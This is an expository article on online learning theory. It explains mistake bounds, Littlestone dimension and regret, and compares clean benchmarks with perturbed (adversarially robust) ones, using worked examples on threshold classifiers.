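# Clean and perturbed benchmarks in online learning: how mistake bounds differ from robust accuracy

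## What do mistake bounds and regret measure?

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies prediction one example at a time. A learner sees each input, predicts its label, and then finds out the true label. Theorists measure its performance in two main ways. A mistake bound is an upper limit on the learner's total errors on any sequence that some predictor in a known class labels perfectly. Regret is used when no predictor in the class is perfect. It is the learner's total errors minus those of the best fixed predictor in the class.

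In their standard form, mistake bounds and regret count errors on the inputs as they arrive. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an adversary picks to make a predictor err. In *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025), the adversary may move an input x to any point in the ball B(x,γ), which contains every input within distance γ of x. A predictor that errs anywhere in that ball commits a robust error. Which problems count as learnable depends on whether the learner, its rival or both must face such perturbations.

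### The online game

Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Online Learning*, gives the example of a forecaster who must announce every night whether it will rain the next day. There is no training set. Each day is first a test and then, once the weather is in, a lesson. Formally the game runs for T rounds, and round t goes like this:

1. The adversary picks an input xₜ and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner predicts a label ŷₜ, either 0 or 1.
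3. The adversary reveals the true label yₜ, and the learner has made a mistake if ŷₜ ≠ yₜ.

This setting does not assume that the inputs come from a probability distribution or that later rounds resemble earlier ones. Without further restrictions, the adversary can contradict every prediction, so the learner makes a mistake in all T rounds.

One way to make the game interesting is to restrict the adversary to realizable sequences. The learner knows in advance a hypothesis class H, a set of predictors that are each a fixed rule from inputs to labels. A sequence is realizable if at least one predictor in H labels every round correctly. The learner does not know which predictor that is but can hope to find out, and a mistake bound limits how many errors it makes along the way, however long the game lasts. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, worked out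 the theory of this case for deterministic learners.

### Halving

Suppose H is finite. The simplest strategy keeps a list of the predictors that agree with every label so far and follows any one of them. Each mistake removes at least one predictor from the list, so the learner makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes. The Halving algorithm instead predicts the label that more of the remaining predictors assign to xₜ, then removes every predictor that was wrong. It makes at most log₂|H| mistakes.

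- At each mistake the majority was wrong, so at least half of the surviving predictors go.
- After M mistakes, at most |H| / 2ᴹ predictors survive.
- The perfect predictor always survives, so 1 ≤ |H| / 2ᴹ, and therefore M ≤ log₂|H|.

As a running example, take the threshold predictor with parameter θ, which outputs 1 if x ≥ θ and 0 otherwise. On a class of 1,024 different thresholds between 0 and 1, Halving is essentially binary search and makes at most 10 mistakes. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer, because the best possible bound for a chain of c thresholds is log₂ c, rounded down (Daga and Ramu, 2026, *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*).

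The size of a class is still a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. Littlestone considered the class whose predictors each output 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. With 1,024 points, this class again has 1,024 predictors and a counting bound of 10, but Halving makes at most one mistake. It predicts 0 until it gets the special point wrong, and that mistake identifies the correct predictor.

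A mistake bound limits how many errors a learner makes but not when they occur. Littlestone noted that an adversary could repeat one input as often as it liked before presenting inputs the learner was not ready for. A learner with a bound of 10 may therefore go a million rounds without error and still have all 10 mistakes ahead of it. When an adversary chooses the inputs, a long run without errors is no evidence about how the learner will do on the next one, whereas it would be if the inputs were sampled at random.

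### Mistake trees and two dimensions

The quantity that captures difficulty is defined using a binary tree of the adversary's possible choices. Each internal node has an input, and the two branches below it have the two possible labels. H shatters the tree if, for every path from root to leaf, some predictor in H agrees with all the labels along the path.

Four thresholds, θ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, are enough to build a tree of depth 2 with the input 0.5 at its root. If the label there is 0, the threshold must lie above 0.5, which leaves 0.6 and 0.8. The next input is then 0.7, where label 1 leaves 0.6 and label 0 leaves 0.8. If the root label is 1, the thresholds 0.2 and 0.4 remain, and the next input is 0.3, where label 1 leaves 0.2 and label 0 leaves 0.4. The adversary can follow the tree down from the root, always choosing the label opposite to the learner's prediction. The learner then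 makes two mistakes, even though one of the four thresholds fits both labels.

The Littlestone dimension d of H is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters, counting only trees whose paths all have the same length. An adversary that walks down this tree can force d mistakes on any deterministic learner. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more. It works like Halving, except that it compares the two groups of surviving predictors by Littlestone dimension rather than size, and follows the group with the larger dimension. If a mistake left the dimension unchanged, both groups would have the same dimension as the full set of predictors that survived before the mistake. Joining the two groups' deepest trees under the current input would then give a tree one level deeper than that set can shatter, which is impossible. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least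 one, and a single remaining predictor has dimension 0, so the Littlestone dimension is exactly the optimal deterministic mistake bound. Random guessing does not help much, because an adversary that picks its path through the tree by coin flips still forces d/2 mistakes on average.

"Optimal" refers only to the worst case. For the class of intervals on a line of points, the natural learner waits for a first positive example and then runs a binary search for each endpoint. Daga and Ramu found that an adversary can force this learner to make one more mistake than the optimum for 50,847 of the domain sizes below 100,000. On seven points, for example, the worst case is five mistakes instead of four. But their optimal learner makes more mistakes on average than the natural one on random streams, so choosing between the two requires knowing what sort of sequence to expect.

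The VC dimension, an older, related measure named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. It equals 1 for thresholds, as Sutherland (2025) shows in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*. Thresholds can give a single point, such as 0.3, either label. They can give two points, such as 0.3 and 0.7, the labels 00, 01 and 11 but not 10, because a threshold that outputs 1 at 0.3 must also output 1 at 0.7.

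*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) defines the VC dimension as the depth of the deepest shattered tree that has the same input at every node of a level. The Littlestone dimension allows different inputs within a level, so it is never smaller than the VC dimension. In the example with four thresholds, the second input was 0.7 after one answer and 0.3 after the other, and choosing it based on the first answer raises the depth from 1 to 2.

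The VC dimension determines whether a class can be learned from random samples. If examples are drawn independently from one distribution, a sample of order (VC + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to get within ε of the best error rate in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. Finite VC dimension is not enough for online learning against an adversary.

### Thresholds and the bisecting adversary

Now allow every threshold θ in [0,1], not just 1,024 of them. The VC dimension is still 1. The Littlestone dimension is infinite, and Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, prove it with an adversary that a child could play. It always asks about the midpoint of the interval in which the threshold could still lie, and whatever the learner predicts, it announces the opposite. A possible opening:

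| Round | Input | Prediction | True label | Where θ can still lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | above 1/2, up to 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1 | above 1/2, up to 3/4 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 0 | 1 | above 1/2, up to 5/8 |
| 4 | 9/16 | 1 | 0 | above 9/16, up to 5/8 |

The learner has been wrong in all four rounds, but any threshold in the last interval, such as 0.6, labels all four inputs correctly. The game can continue this way indefinitely because the interval's width after t rounds is 2⁻ᵗ, which is never zero. The learner is wrong in every round, and there is always a threshold that labels every input so far correctly.

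Threshold classifiers, one of the simplest classes in machine learning, are unlearnable online only if the adversary can choose inputs with unlimited precision. After 20 rounds, all its remaining inputs lie in an interval less than a millionth wide. If the threshold had to come from a grid of a billion values, a learner using binary search would make at most 29 mistakes. The infinite Littlestone dimension comes entirely from inputs that get closer and closer to the boundary.

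### Regret

Realizability is a strong assumption. In the agnostic setting nobody assumes that any predictor in H is perfect, and an absolute limit on mistakes is then out of reach. The learner competes instead with a comparator, a fixed predictor from H that it meets in hindsight. The number of errors charged to the best comparator is the benchmark. In the standard theory it counts clean errors, those on the inputs as shown, and goes by the name OPT:

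OPT = the minimum, over h in H, of the number of rounds with h(xₜ) ≠ yₜ

Regret = the number of rounds with ŷₜ ≠ yₜ, minus OPT

On a realizable sequence, OPT is zero and regret equals the number of mistakes. In general, theorists call a class online learnable if some learner's expected regret grows more slowly than T against every adversary, so regret per round goes to zero.

A deterministic learner cannot guarantee sublinear regret, even against just two predictors, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. The adversary can choose every label to contradict the learner's prediction, so the learner makes T mistakes in T rounds while one of the two predictors makes at most T/2. The learner's regret is therefore at least T/2. The usual remedy is to let the learner randomise and require the adversary to fix yₜ before seeing the prediction.

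Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, is the standard algorithm under these rules. It treats N predictors as experts and gives each a starting weight of 1. In each round it predicts 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight on experts that predict 1. When the label arrives, it multiplies each wrong expert's weight by e^(−η), where η is a learning rate. An expert's weight shrinks with each mistake but never reaches zero, so a single noisy label can't permanently remove the best predictor, as it could under Halving.

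The regret bound follows from watching the total weight, which begins at N. Write pₜ for the learner's probability of error in round t, which is the share of weight on experts that err. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, shows that the logarithm of the total weight changes by at most −ηpₜ + η²/8 in that round. Summing over all rounds gives an upper limit on the final total. There is a lower limit too, because the total is at least the weight of the best expert, e^(−ηm) if that expert made m errors. Putting the two together,

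expected errors − m ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). Kandasamy's *Online learning* uses looser inequalities and gets 2√(T ln N), which grows at the same rate but has a constant nearly three times as large.

For the 1,024 thresholds and 10,000 rounds, the bound allows about 186 more errors than the best threshold makes, which is under 2% of the rounds. Over a million rounds, it allows about 1,862 more, or 0.2%. A learner with low regret can still predict badly if the benchmark does too. For example, if the best threshold errs 4,000 times in 10,000 rounds, the bound allows the learner about 4,186 errors in expectation.

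The bound is useless when N is infinite. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) solves this problem for classes of finite Littlestone dimension d by using a finite set of experts instead of making every predictor an expert. Each expert runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm and flips the algorithm's prediction in a preselected set of at most d rounds. The algorithm makes at most d mistakes when the labels come from a predictor in H, so for every such predictor, one of the experts makes the same predictions on the given sequence. There are roughly Tᵈ experts, so multiplicative weights has regret of at most about √(dT ln T / 2).

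They also proved that no learner can guarantee regret below √(dT/8) on every sequence. Their adversary takes a mistake tree of depth d, spends T/d rounds on each node along a path, and flips a coin for every label. Any learner is wrong on half the rounds on average, while the best predictor in hindsight predicts the majority label at each node and so makes fewer mistakes. The upper and lower bounds still differed by a factor of √(ln T). *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) removed that factor by proving that the optimal regret is of order √(dT).

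For thresholds on [0,1], d is infinite, and even a randomised learner cannot guarantee sublinear regret. Suppose the adversary bisects as before but chooses each label by a coin flip. The learner then errs in half of the rounds on average, while some threshold fits every label, so the expected regret is T/2.

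## What separates an error on a clean input from an error on a perturbed one?

A clean error is a wrong label on the input as it arrived, whereas a robust error is a wrong label anywhere in the perturbation set U(x), the inputs that an adversary may substitute for x. The robust loss of a predictor h on the example (x, y) is 1 if h makes a robust error and 0 if it does not:

robust loss = max over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y]

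The indicator 1[h(z) ≠ y] equals 1 when h mislabels z and 0 otherwise. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) lets U(x) be any set of inputs. The examples below use the ball B(x,γ), which contains x.

### Clean errors and boundary errors

Since x belongs to its own ball, every clean error is also a robust error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the remaining robust errors boundary errors. In a boundary error, h is right at x but wrong somewhere else in U(x), so its decision boundary must pass close to x. Every robust error is either clean or boundary and never both, which gives an exact split:

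robust errors = clean errors + boundary errors

*Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a more general form of this split, in which the worst-case loss at radius ε equals the clean loss plus an increment that depends on ε. Under 0-1 loss, the increment is 1 for a boundary error and 0 otherwise. Increasing the radius can turn a correct answer into a boundary error, but not the reverse.

The robust loss is the same whether a classifier mislabels part of the ball or all of it. For example, if the input is 0.47 with label 0 and γ = 0.05, the ball runs from 0.42 to 0.52. The threshold 0.5 mislabels only the top fifth of the ball and the threshold 0.1 mislabels all of it, but both have a robust loss of 1.

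### Four points and two different winners

Now let the sequence consist of four inputs: 0.20 and 0.47 with label 0, and 0.52 and 0.90 with label 1. The radius is still 0.05. The threshold 0.5 labels all four correctly, but the adversary can push 0.47 up to 0.51 or pull 0.52 down to 0.48, and the threshold is then wrong. It therefore has no clean errors and two robust ones. Other thresholds do better under attack:

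| Threshold θ | Clean errors | Boundary errors | Robust errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.25, up to 0.47 | 1 (at 0.47) | 0 | 1 |
| above 0.47, up to 0.52 | 0 | 2 (at 0.47 and 0.52) | 2 |
| above 0.52, up to 0.85 | 1 (at 0.52) | 0 | 1 |

Every threshold outside these ranges makes two robust errors. The clean benchmark OPT is therefore 0 and the perturbed benchmark OPT_pert is 1, and no threshold attains both. A threshold such as 0.4 misclassifies 0.47 but lies well away from the other three points.

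The perturbed benchmark also depends on the radius γ. At γ = 0 it equals OPT, as Montasser and colleagues point out in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*. On these four points it stays at 0 until γ reaches 0.025, where the balls around 0.47 and 0.52 first touch. It is then 1 until γ reaches 0.215, and 2 from there on. By γ = 1 each ball covers the whole interval, so a classifier can be robustly correct on a point only if it gives every input the same label.

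*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) uses an extreme case to show that perturbations can make learning easier. The class contains every possible predictor, so its VC dimension is infinite, and the adversary may replace any input with any other. Only the two constant predictors are then useful benchmarks. If one of them is perfect, a single example identifies it.

The two benchmarks can differ greatly. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are spread evenly over [0,1], the labels alternate in stripes of width ε, and the adversary may move an input by up to ε. A predictor that follows the stripes has a clean error rate of 0% but a robust error rate of 100%, because the adversary can always move an input into a stripe with the opposite label. A predictor that always outputs 1 has clean and robust error rates of 50%, and no predictor can achieve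 a lower robust error rate here.

### Four ways to keep score

The learner and the comparator can each be evaluated on clean or perturbed inputs, independently of each other. M is the number of clean errors the learner makes over the whole sequence, and M_pert is the number of robust errors. To count robust errors, we follow Ashkezari and treat the learner as if it committed to a full predictor hₜ at the start of each round and then incurred the robust loss of hₜ on (xₜ, yₜ).

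The last two columns of the table give the regret on the four points above for a learner that plays the threshold 0.5 in every round and for one that always plays 0.4.

| Learner's errors | Benchmark | Regret | Who uses it | Always 0.5 | Always 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | M − OPT | Standard online learning | 0 | 1 |
| Clean | Perturbed | M − OPT_pert | Montasser and colleagues (2025) | −1 | 0 |
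| Robust | Perturbed | M_pert − OPT_pert | Ashkezari | 1 | 0 |
| Robust | Clean | M_pert − OPT | Zhang and colleagues, for random samples | 2 | 1 |

The −1 is not a slip. A learner that faces clean inputs can beat a comparator that has to survive perturbations.

The clean benchmark is never larger than the perturbed one. To see this, let h* be the predictor in the class with the fewest robust errors. OPT cannot exceed the number of its clean errors, and each of those is also a robust error, so

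OPT ≤ clean errors of h* ≤ robust errors of h* = OPT_pert.

For the same reason M ≤ M_pert. The two inequalities settle which guarantees imply which:

- An upper bound on M_pert − OPT is the strongest. Replacing M_pert with M, or OPT with OPT_pert, can only lower the regret, so the same bound holds for all four.
- An upper bound on M − OPT_pert is the weakest, and any of the other three implies it. The earlier limit of about 186 errors above OPT for multiplicative weights, for example, is also a limit on its errors above OPT_pert.
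- Bounds on M − OPT and on M_pert − OPT_pert do not imply each other. In the table, the learner that plays 0.5 does better on M − OPT, and the one that plays 0.4 does better on M_pert − OPT_pert.

A bound relative to the perturbed benchmark becomes a bound relative to the clean one when the difference between the benchmarks is added, since M − OPT = (M − OPT_pert) + (OPT_pert − OPT). A guarantee against OPT_pert is therefore nearly as good as a standard one when few inputs lie near the best boundary, but it can be much weaker when many do.

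### A robust comparator does not make the learner robust

Low regret against OPT_pert is not evidence that the learner withstands perturbations. Suppose the inputs 0.20 (label 0) and 0.90 (label 1) alternate for 10,000 rounds, again with γ = 0.05. The threshold 0.5 makes no robust errors, so OPT_pert is 0. A learner that always plays the threshold 0.21 makes no clean errors, so its regret against OPT_pert is also 0, the lowest possible on this sequence. But an adversary could move 0.20 to 0.22 every time it came up, and the learner would then be wrong in 5,000 rounds.

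Montasser and colleagues (2025) show that competing with OPT_pert is equivalent to online learning with a class of partial concepts, which are predictors that may be undefined on some inputs. Each h becomes a partial concept that keeps its label at x if h gives that label to the whole ball around x, and is undefined at x otherwise. An undefined value counts as an error for the comparator, but the learner is tested only at x.

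The 2022 paper by Montasser and colleagues has a footnote on the same point for random samples. Robust realizability, the condition that some predictor in the class has no robust error, is "just an assumption on the data-distribution" when it is expressed through partial concepts. A learner for partial concepts is guaranteed to make few errors on fresh samples, but not on perturbed versions of them. Showing that the learner is robust requires a bound on M_pert, which is a different problem with different algorithms.

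### Why a perturbed learner cannot match a clean comparator

The strongest guarantee, a small value of M_pert − OPT, is impossible in general, as an example with two points shows. In each round, a fair coin flip determines whether the point is 0.47 with label 0 or 0.52 with label 1. The threshold 0.5 classifies both correctly, so OPT is 0.

The input 0.50 lies in both balls, and a predictor can give it only one label. The predictor makes a robust error whenever 0.47 comes up if that label is 1, and whenever 0.52 comes up if it is 0. Every predictor therefore has a robust error rate of at least 1/2, and every learner's expected regret against OPT is at least T/2. More data would not help, because the argument holds even for a learner that knows the two points, their labels and the coin.

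Randomising does not help either. Suppose the learner outputs 1 at the input 0.50 with probability p. Its chance of being right under attack is then at most p for 0.52 and at most 1 − p for 0.47, so the average over the two points is at most 1/2. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) extends this argument to whole datasets with a conflict graph. The vertices are the labelled points, and an edge joins two points with opposite labels and overlapping neighbourhoods. For any two joined points, the probabilities of a correct answer under attack add up to at most 1. Minimising the expected loss under these constraints gives the lowest robust loss any classifier could achieve on the dataset.

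The earlier four-point example has a single edge, between 0.47 and 0.52, so every predictor makes at least one robust error there. OPT_pert would therefore still be 1 even if the class were much richer than thresholds.

The two-point game is easy against the perturbed benchmark. OPT_pert is the number of times the rarer of the two points appears, which averages about T/2 − 0.4√T. A learner that always plays the threshold 0.4 makes T/2 robust errors on average. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected regret is about 40 against OPT_pert and 5,000 against OPT.

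The gap between robust error and the best clean error can still be a useful diagnostic. Zhang and colleagues divide it into the amount by which the learner's clean error exceeds the best possible and the learner's boundary error. Their training method, TRADES, minimises a smooth stand-in for each part, with a weight that balances the two. Better training can drive the first part towards zero, but the second depends on how much data lies near the boundary. In the striped example, one extreme of the weight leads to the predictor that follows the stripes and the other to the constant predictor.

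The size of the gap also depends on whether error is measured at the worst point of the ball. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a case where the gap stays constant as the number of dimensions d grows if the classifier has to withstand every perturbation. If it may fail on a fixed fraction of them, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

### Which label does a perturbed input have?

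So far, we have assumed that every point in the ball around x has the same label as x. In the example, this assumption gives the input 0.51 label 0 when the adversary reaches it from 0.47, but label 1 when the adversary reaches it from 0.52. If a true rule c gives every input its label, one of these labels must be wrong.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the convention that keeps the label of x "constant-in-the-ball". The alternative, "exact-in-the-ball", compares h(z) with the true label of z. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call the same two definitions corrupted-instance and error-region risk. They add prediction-change risk, which asks only whether h(z) differs from h(x). On the four points, with the threshold 0.5 as the true rule, the number of robust errors depends heavily on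 the definition:

| Definition | h errs at z if | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-in-the-ball | h(z) ≠ c(x) | 2 | 1 |
| Exact-in-the-ball | h(z) ≠ c(z) | 0 | 2 |
| Prediction-change | h(z) ≠ h(x) | 2 | 0 |

The first two definitions rank the thresholds in opposite orders. The third gives the threshold 0.4 a perfect score even though that threshold mislabels the input 0.47, because it assigns the same wrong label to every point in the ball.

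Constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball agree whenever the true rule gives the entire ball one label, because then c(z) = c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call this condition truth proximity, and it holds for 0.20 and 0.90. Prediction-change agrees with the other two if h is also right at x. Where truth proximity fails, neither of the first two definitions is always stricter. With 0.47 as the only input, the threshold 0.6 has no constant-in-the-ball error but has an exact-in-the-ball error, because it outputs 0 at 0.51, where the true label is 1.

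In simple classes, a learner can look far more robust under prediction-change than under exact-in-the-ball. Diochnos and colleagues studied monotone conjunctions, rules that output 1 when every bit in a chosen set is 1, on uniformly random bit strings. Suppose the learner's rule has 20 bits and the true rule has 3. By their formulas, an adversary must flip about 10 bits on average to change the learner's prediction. However, four flips are always enough to reach an input where the two rules disagree.

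The main objection to constant-in-the-ball is that the true rule can have errors under it. Gourdeau and colleagues give parity functions as an example. A parity function outputs 1 if a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones, so flipping any bit in the set changes the output. If the adversary may flip one bit, the true parity function has a constant-in-the-ball error on every input. Under exact-in-the-ball, the true rule never has an error, so if it belongs to the class, both benchmarks are zero and the two-point argument above no longer applies.

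According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), as the ball grows to cover the whole space, the best predictor becomes a constant function under the first convention and the true rule under the second. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) uses exact-in-the-ball because much of the data in its problems lies near the decision boundary, where the two conventions differ most.

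But exact-in-the-ball has difficulties too. Suppose the true rule copies either the first or the second bit of the input, and these two bits always agree in the data, so no sample can reveal which one matters. Once the adversary flips one of them, the two candidate rules disagree. Any predictor must then be wrong under at least one rule, so its robust error averaged over the two is at least 1/2. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this to nearly every class on strings of bits, showing that a learner with only a reasonable number of random examples cannot be robust under every distribution, even if the adversary can flip only one bit.

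Exact-in-the-ball error is also hard to measure, because it requires the true labels of inputs that nobody has labelled. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) therefore uses the corrupted-instance definition, which requires only h and the label of x.

A small perturbation can change what a person sees in an image, so the usual reason for keeping the original label does not always hold. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that when images were altered within the permitted distance, people in many cases no longer gave the original label. Models trained to resist ordinary perturbations agreed with people less often on these images, because they had learned to keep their answer where it should have changed. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people also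 failed to classify much of the perturbed data that the best model got wrong. Some of the robust error counted on such tests is therefore doubtful.

One remedy is to change the perturbation set so that truth proximity holds. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) measures the size of a perturbation so that the true rule is robust by construction. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) lets the size of the ball vary from input to input. A predictor must keep its label constant around x only as far as a chosen best predictor does, so the best predictor's robust loss equals its clean loss. Both proposals require some knowledge of the true rule or the best predictor, which a learner usually lacks.

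The online papers by Montasser and colleagues and by Ashkezari keep the label of the clean input. In their games, the adversary reveals a label yₜ only for xₜ and not for the other points in the ball. In the agnostic setting, the labels need not follow any rule, so the same input may appear twice with different labels, in which case c(z) has no meaning.

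## Why compare a learner with a predictor judged on perturbed inputs?

Researchers introduced the perturbed benchmark to online learning to get around the impossibility result for thresholds on [0,1], where an adversary can force an expected regret of T/2 against the clean benchmark. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) notes that an adversary can do the same for every class with infinite Littlestone dimension.

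Earlier ways around this result restrict the data. One assumes a margin, so that every input lies at least some fixed distance from the best boundary. Another limits the distributions from which the adversary may draw its inputs. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) analyses the second approach for thresholds. Its proof cuts the interval so that no permitted distribution puts more than a small probability ε between neighbouring cuts. This condition rules out the bisecting adversary, which puts all its probability on a single point.

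Montasser and colleagues (2025) leave the sequence unchanged and change the comparator, which they call "relaxing the notion of optimality". They took the idea partly from *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024), which studied random samples and aimed for faster algorithms. In that paper, the learner trains on the original data but only has to match the best classifier under small Gaussian perturbations, so an adversary gains less by placing points very close to the decision boundary. Montasser and colleagues use the same approach to reduce regret instead of running time.

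### What the perturbed benchmark counts

For a class H and a radius γ, the definition is

OPT_pert = min over h in H of Σₜ max over z in B(xₜ,γ) of 1[h(z) ≠ yₜ]

The maximum is the robust loss of h in round t, so the sum is the number of robust errors h makes, and OPT_pert is the smallest such number over all h. At γ = 0 each ball contains only xₜ, so OPT_pert equals OPT. The learner still predicts at xₜ itself. Ashkezari uses the same comparator but gives the learner a perturbed input.

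If OPT_pert is 0, some predictor in the class correctly labels the whole ball around every input. For thresholds, when both labels occur, this means the lowest input labelled 1 is more than 2γ above the highest input labelled 0.

A gap like that limits how many mistakes the bisecting adversary can force. Suppose γ is 0.01 and the adversary must keep OPT_pert at 0. Each label rules out the thresholds within 0.01 of the input as well as those on the wrong side of it. After five rounds, the remaining thresholds fill an interval about 0.012 wide. Both labels would be possible for a sixth input only if the interval were at least 0.02 wide, so the adversary can force exactly five mistakes. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) gives the formula log₂(B/τ) − 1, rounded down, for thresholds on [0,B] against an adversary of precision τ. For B = 1 and τ = 0.01, the result is also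 5.

The definition of OPT_pert does not require a margin between the inputs and the boundary, and most sequences have none. Adding one input near the boundary raises OPT_pert by at most 1, whereas a guarantee that assumes a margin no longer holds once the sequence contains such an input.

### The bisecting adversary over 10,000 rounds

Now suppose the adversary bisects without restriction for T = 10,000 rounds, choosing each label by a coin flip. *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023) gives the sequence. The first input is 1/2. After round t, the next input is 2^−(t+1) higher if the label was 0 and the same amount lower if it was 1.

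As before, the learner is wrong in half of the 10,000 rounds on average, so its expected number of mistakes is 5,000. A threshold placed where the 10,001st input would fall labels every input correctly, so OPT is 0 and the learner's expected regret is 5,000.

To find OPT_pert at γ = 0.01, look at where the inputs lie:

1. After six rounds, the adversary has narrowed the interval to 1/64, or about 0.016. All 9,994 remaining inputs fall inside it.
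2. Any two of these inputs are less than 0.02 apart, so their balls overlap. No predictor can be robustly correct on two of them that have opposite labels.
3. Every predictor therefore makes a robust error on all the late inputs with label 0 or on all those with label 1. The best choice is to give up the rarer label, which a threshold just over 0.01 to one side of the cluster does.
4. As in the earlier two-point game, the rarer label comes up about T/2 − 0.4√T times on average, which is 4,960 here. The six opening rounds can lower this average by at most about 3.

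OPT_pert is therefore about 4,960, and the learner's expected regret against it is about 40.

| Predictor | Clean errors | Robust errors |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold where the inputs converge | 0 | at least 9,994 |
| Threshold just clear of the cluster, on the better side | about 4,960 | about 4,960 |

The learner makes 5,000 mistakes under either benchmark, which is no better than guessing. Regret falls from 5,000 to 40 only because the perturbed benchmark includes errors on inputs that are too close together for any predictor to separate robustly. The perfect threshold is no longer the comparator, because every input from round 7 onwards is within 0.01 of it.

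A smaller radius would barely change the result. At γ = 0.000001, the inputs take 19 rounds to cluster together instead of six, and OPT_pert still averages at least 4,950.

### When the extra errors are fair

Whether these errors should count depends on whether the fine distinctions between inputs are real. The 10,000th input in the game above has 10,000 decimal places, and 64-bit floating-point numbers could not represent the inputs exactly for much more than 50 rounds. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries*, consider the "infinite resolution" of the bisecting adversary's sequence unreasonable for any real opponent. They show that even exponentially small random noise in the inputs makes thresholds learnable, and call the Littlestone dimension "brittle" for this reason.

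Measurement error is the clearest reason to use the perturbed benchmark. If an instrument is accurate to within 0.01, a reading of 0.500 could come from any true value between 0.490 and 0.510. A threshold of 0.499 may label this reading correctly, but a second measurement of the same object could easily fall on the other side. The perturbed benchmark counts a prediction as correct only if it stays correct under any such change. The instrument's accuracy then determines γ, so nobody has to tune it to the data. The same reasoning applies when differences smaller than γ don't affect the decision.

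### When they hide a failure

Suppose instead that the inputs are the exam scores of 10,000 candidates, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The scores are exact to four decimal places, and all of them lie between 0.49 and 0.51. The pass mark is 0.5, and half the candidates pass. The threshold 0.5 labels every candidate correctly, and Halving would make at most seven mistakes, because thresholds can label the 201 possible scores in only 202 ways.

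At γ = 0.01, however, the balls around any two scores overlap, so OPT_pert is 5,000. A learner that fails every candidate also makes 5,000 errors, so it has zero regret against the perturbed benchmark. Most real cases lie close to the boundary, so the distinctions that the benchmark ignores are the ones that matter here.

OPT_pert is about half the number of rounds both here and against the bisecting adversary, although one problem is easy and the other is impossible, so OPT_pert alone cannot show which kind of sequence the learner faced. Comparing it with OPT, which anyone can compute once the labels are known, at least shows how many errors the guarantee allows, which in both cases is nearly all of them.

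### Choosing the radius

A larger radius makes every ball bigger, so OPT_pert cannot decrease. But the learner also has fewer distinctions to make, so the bound on its regret falls. For thresholds on [0,1], Montasser and colleagues bound the expected regret against OPT_pert by about √(T ln(e/(2γ))).

Suppose T = 10,000 inputs are spread evenly over [0,1] and all labelled by the threshold 0.5. About 2γT of them lie within γ of 0.5, and that threshold makes a robust error on each. For small γ, no other threshold makes fewer robust errors, so OPT_pert is about 20,000γ.

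| Radius γ | OPT_pert | Regret bound | Total errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 162 | 2,162 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 222 | 422 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 269 | 289 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 309 | 311 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 376 | 376 |

The best guarantee comes from a radius γ near 0.001. A radius that is too small weakens the guarantee only slightly, because the regret bound depends only on the logarithm of 1/γ, but one that is too large can weaken it substantially.

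*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* analyses the danger of a large perturbation radius for random samples. It defines a distribution's margin rate as the share of the data within a given distance of the best clean predictor's boundary. If the margin rate at the chosen radius is at most ε, the best robust predictor has a clean error rate within ε of the lowest possible. But a slightly larger radius can make the best clean and best robust predictors disagree on half of the data.

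In the two-point game, for example, OPT_pert over 10,000 rounds is 0 until γ reaches 0.025 and then jumps to about 4,960, because the best comparator now gives both points the same label.

At the largest radii, only constant predictors are robust, so the benchmark is trivial. Random perturbations have a similar limit. In *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025), the benchmark ranges from the ordinary clean one at noise level 0 to random guessing at noise level 1/2. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (2026) describes the aim of this line of work as finding noise levels large enough to make hard problems tractable.

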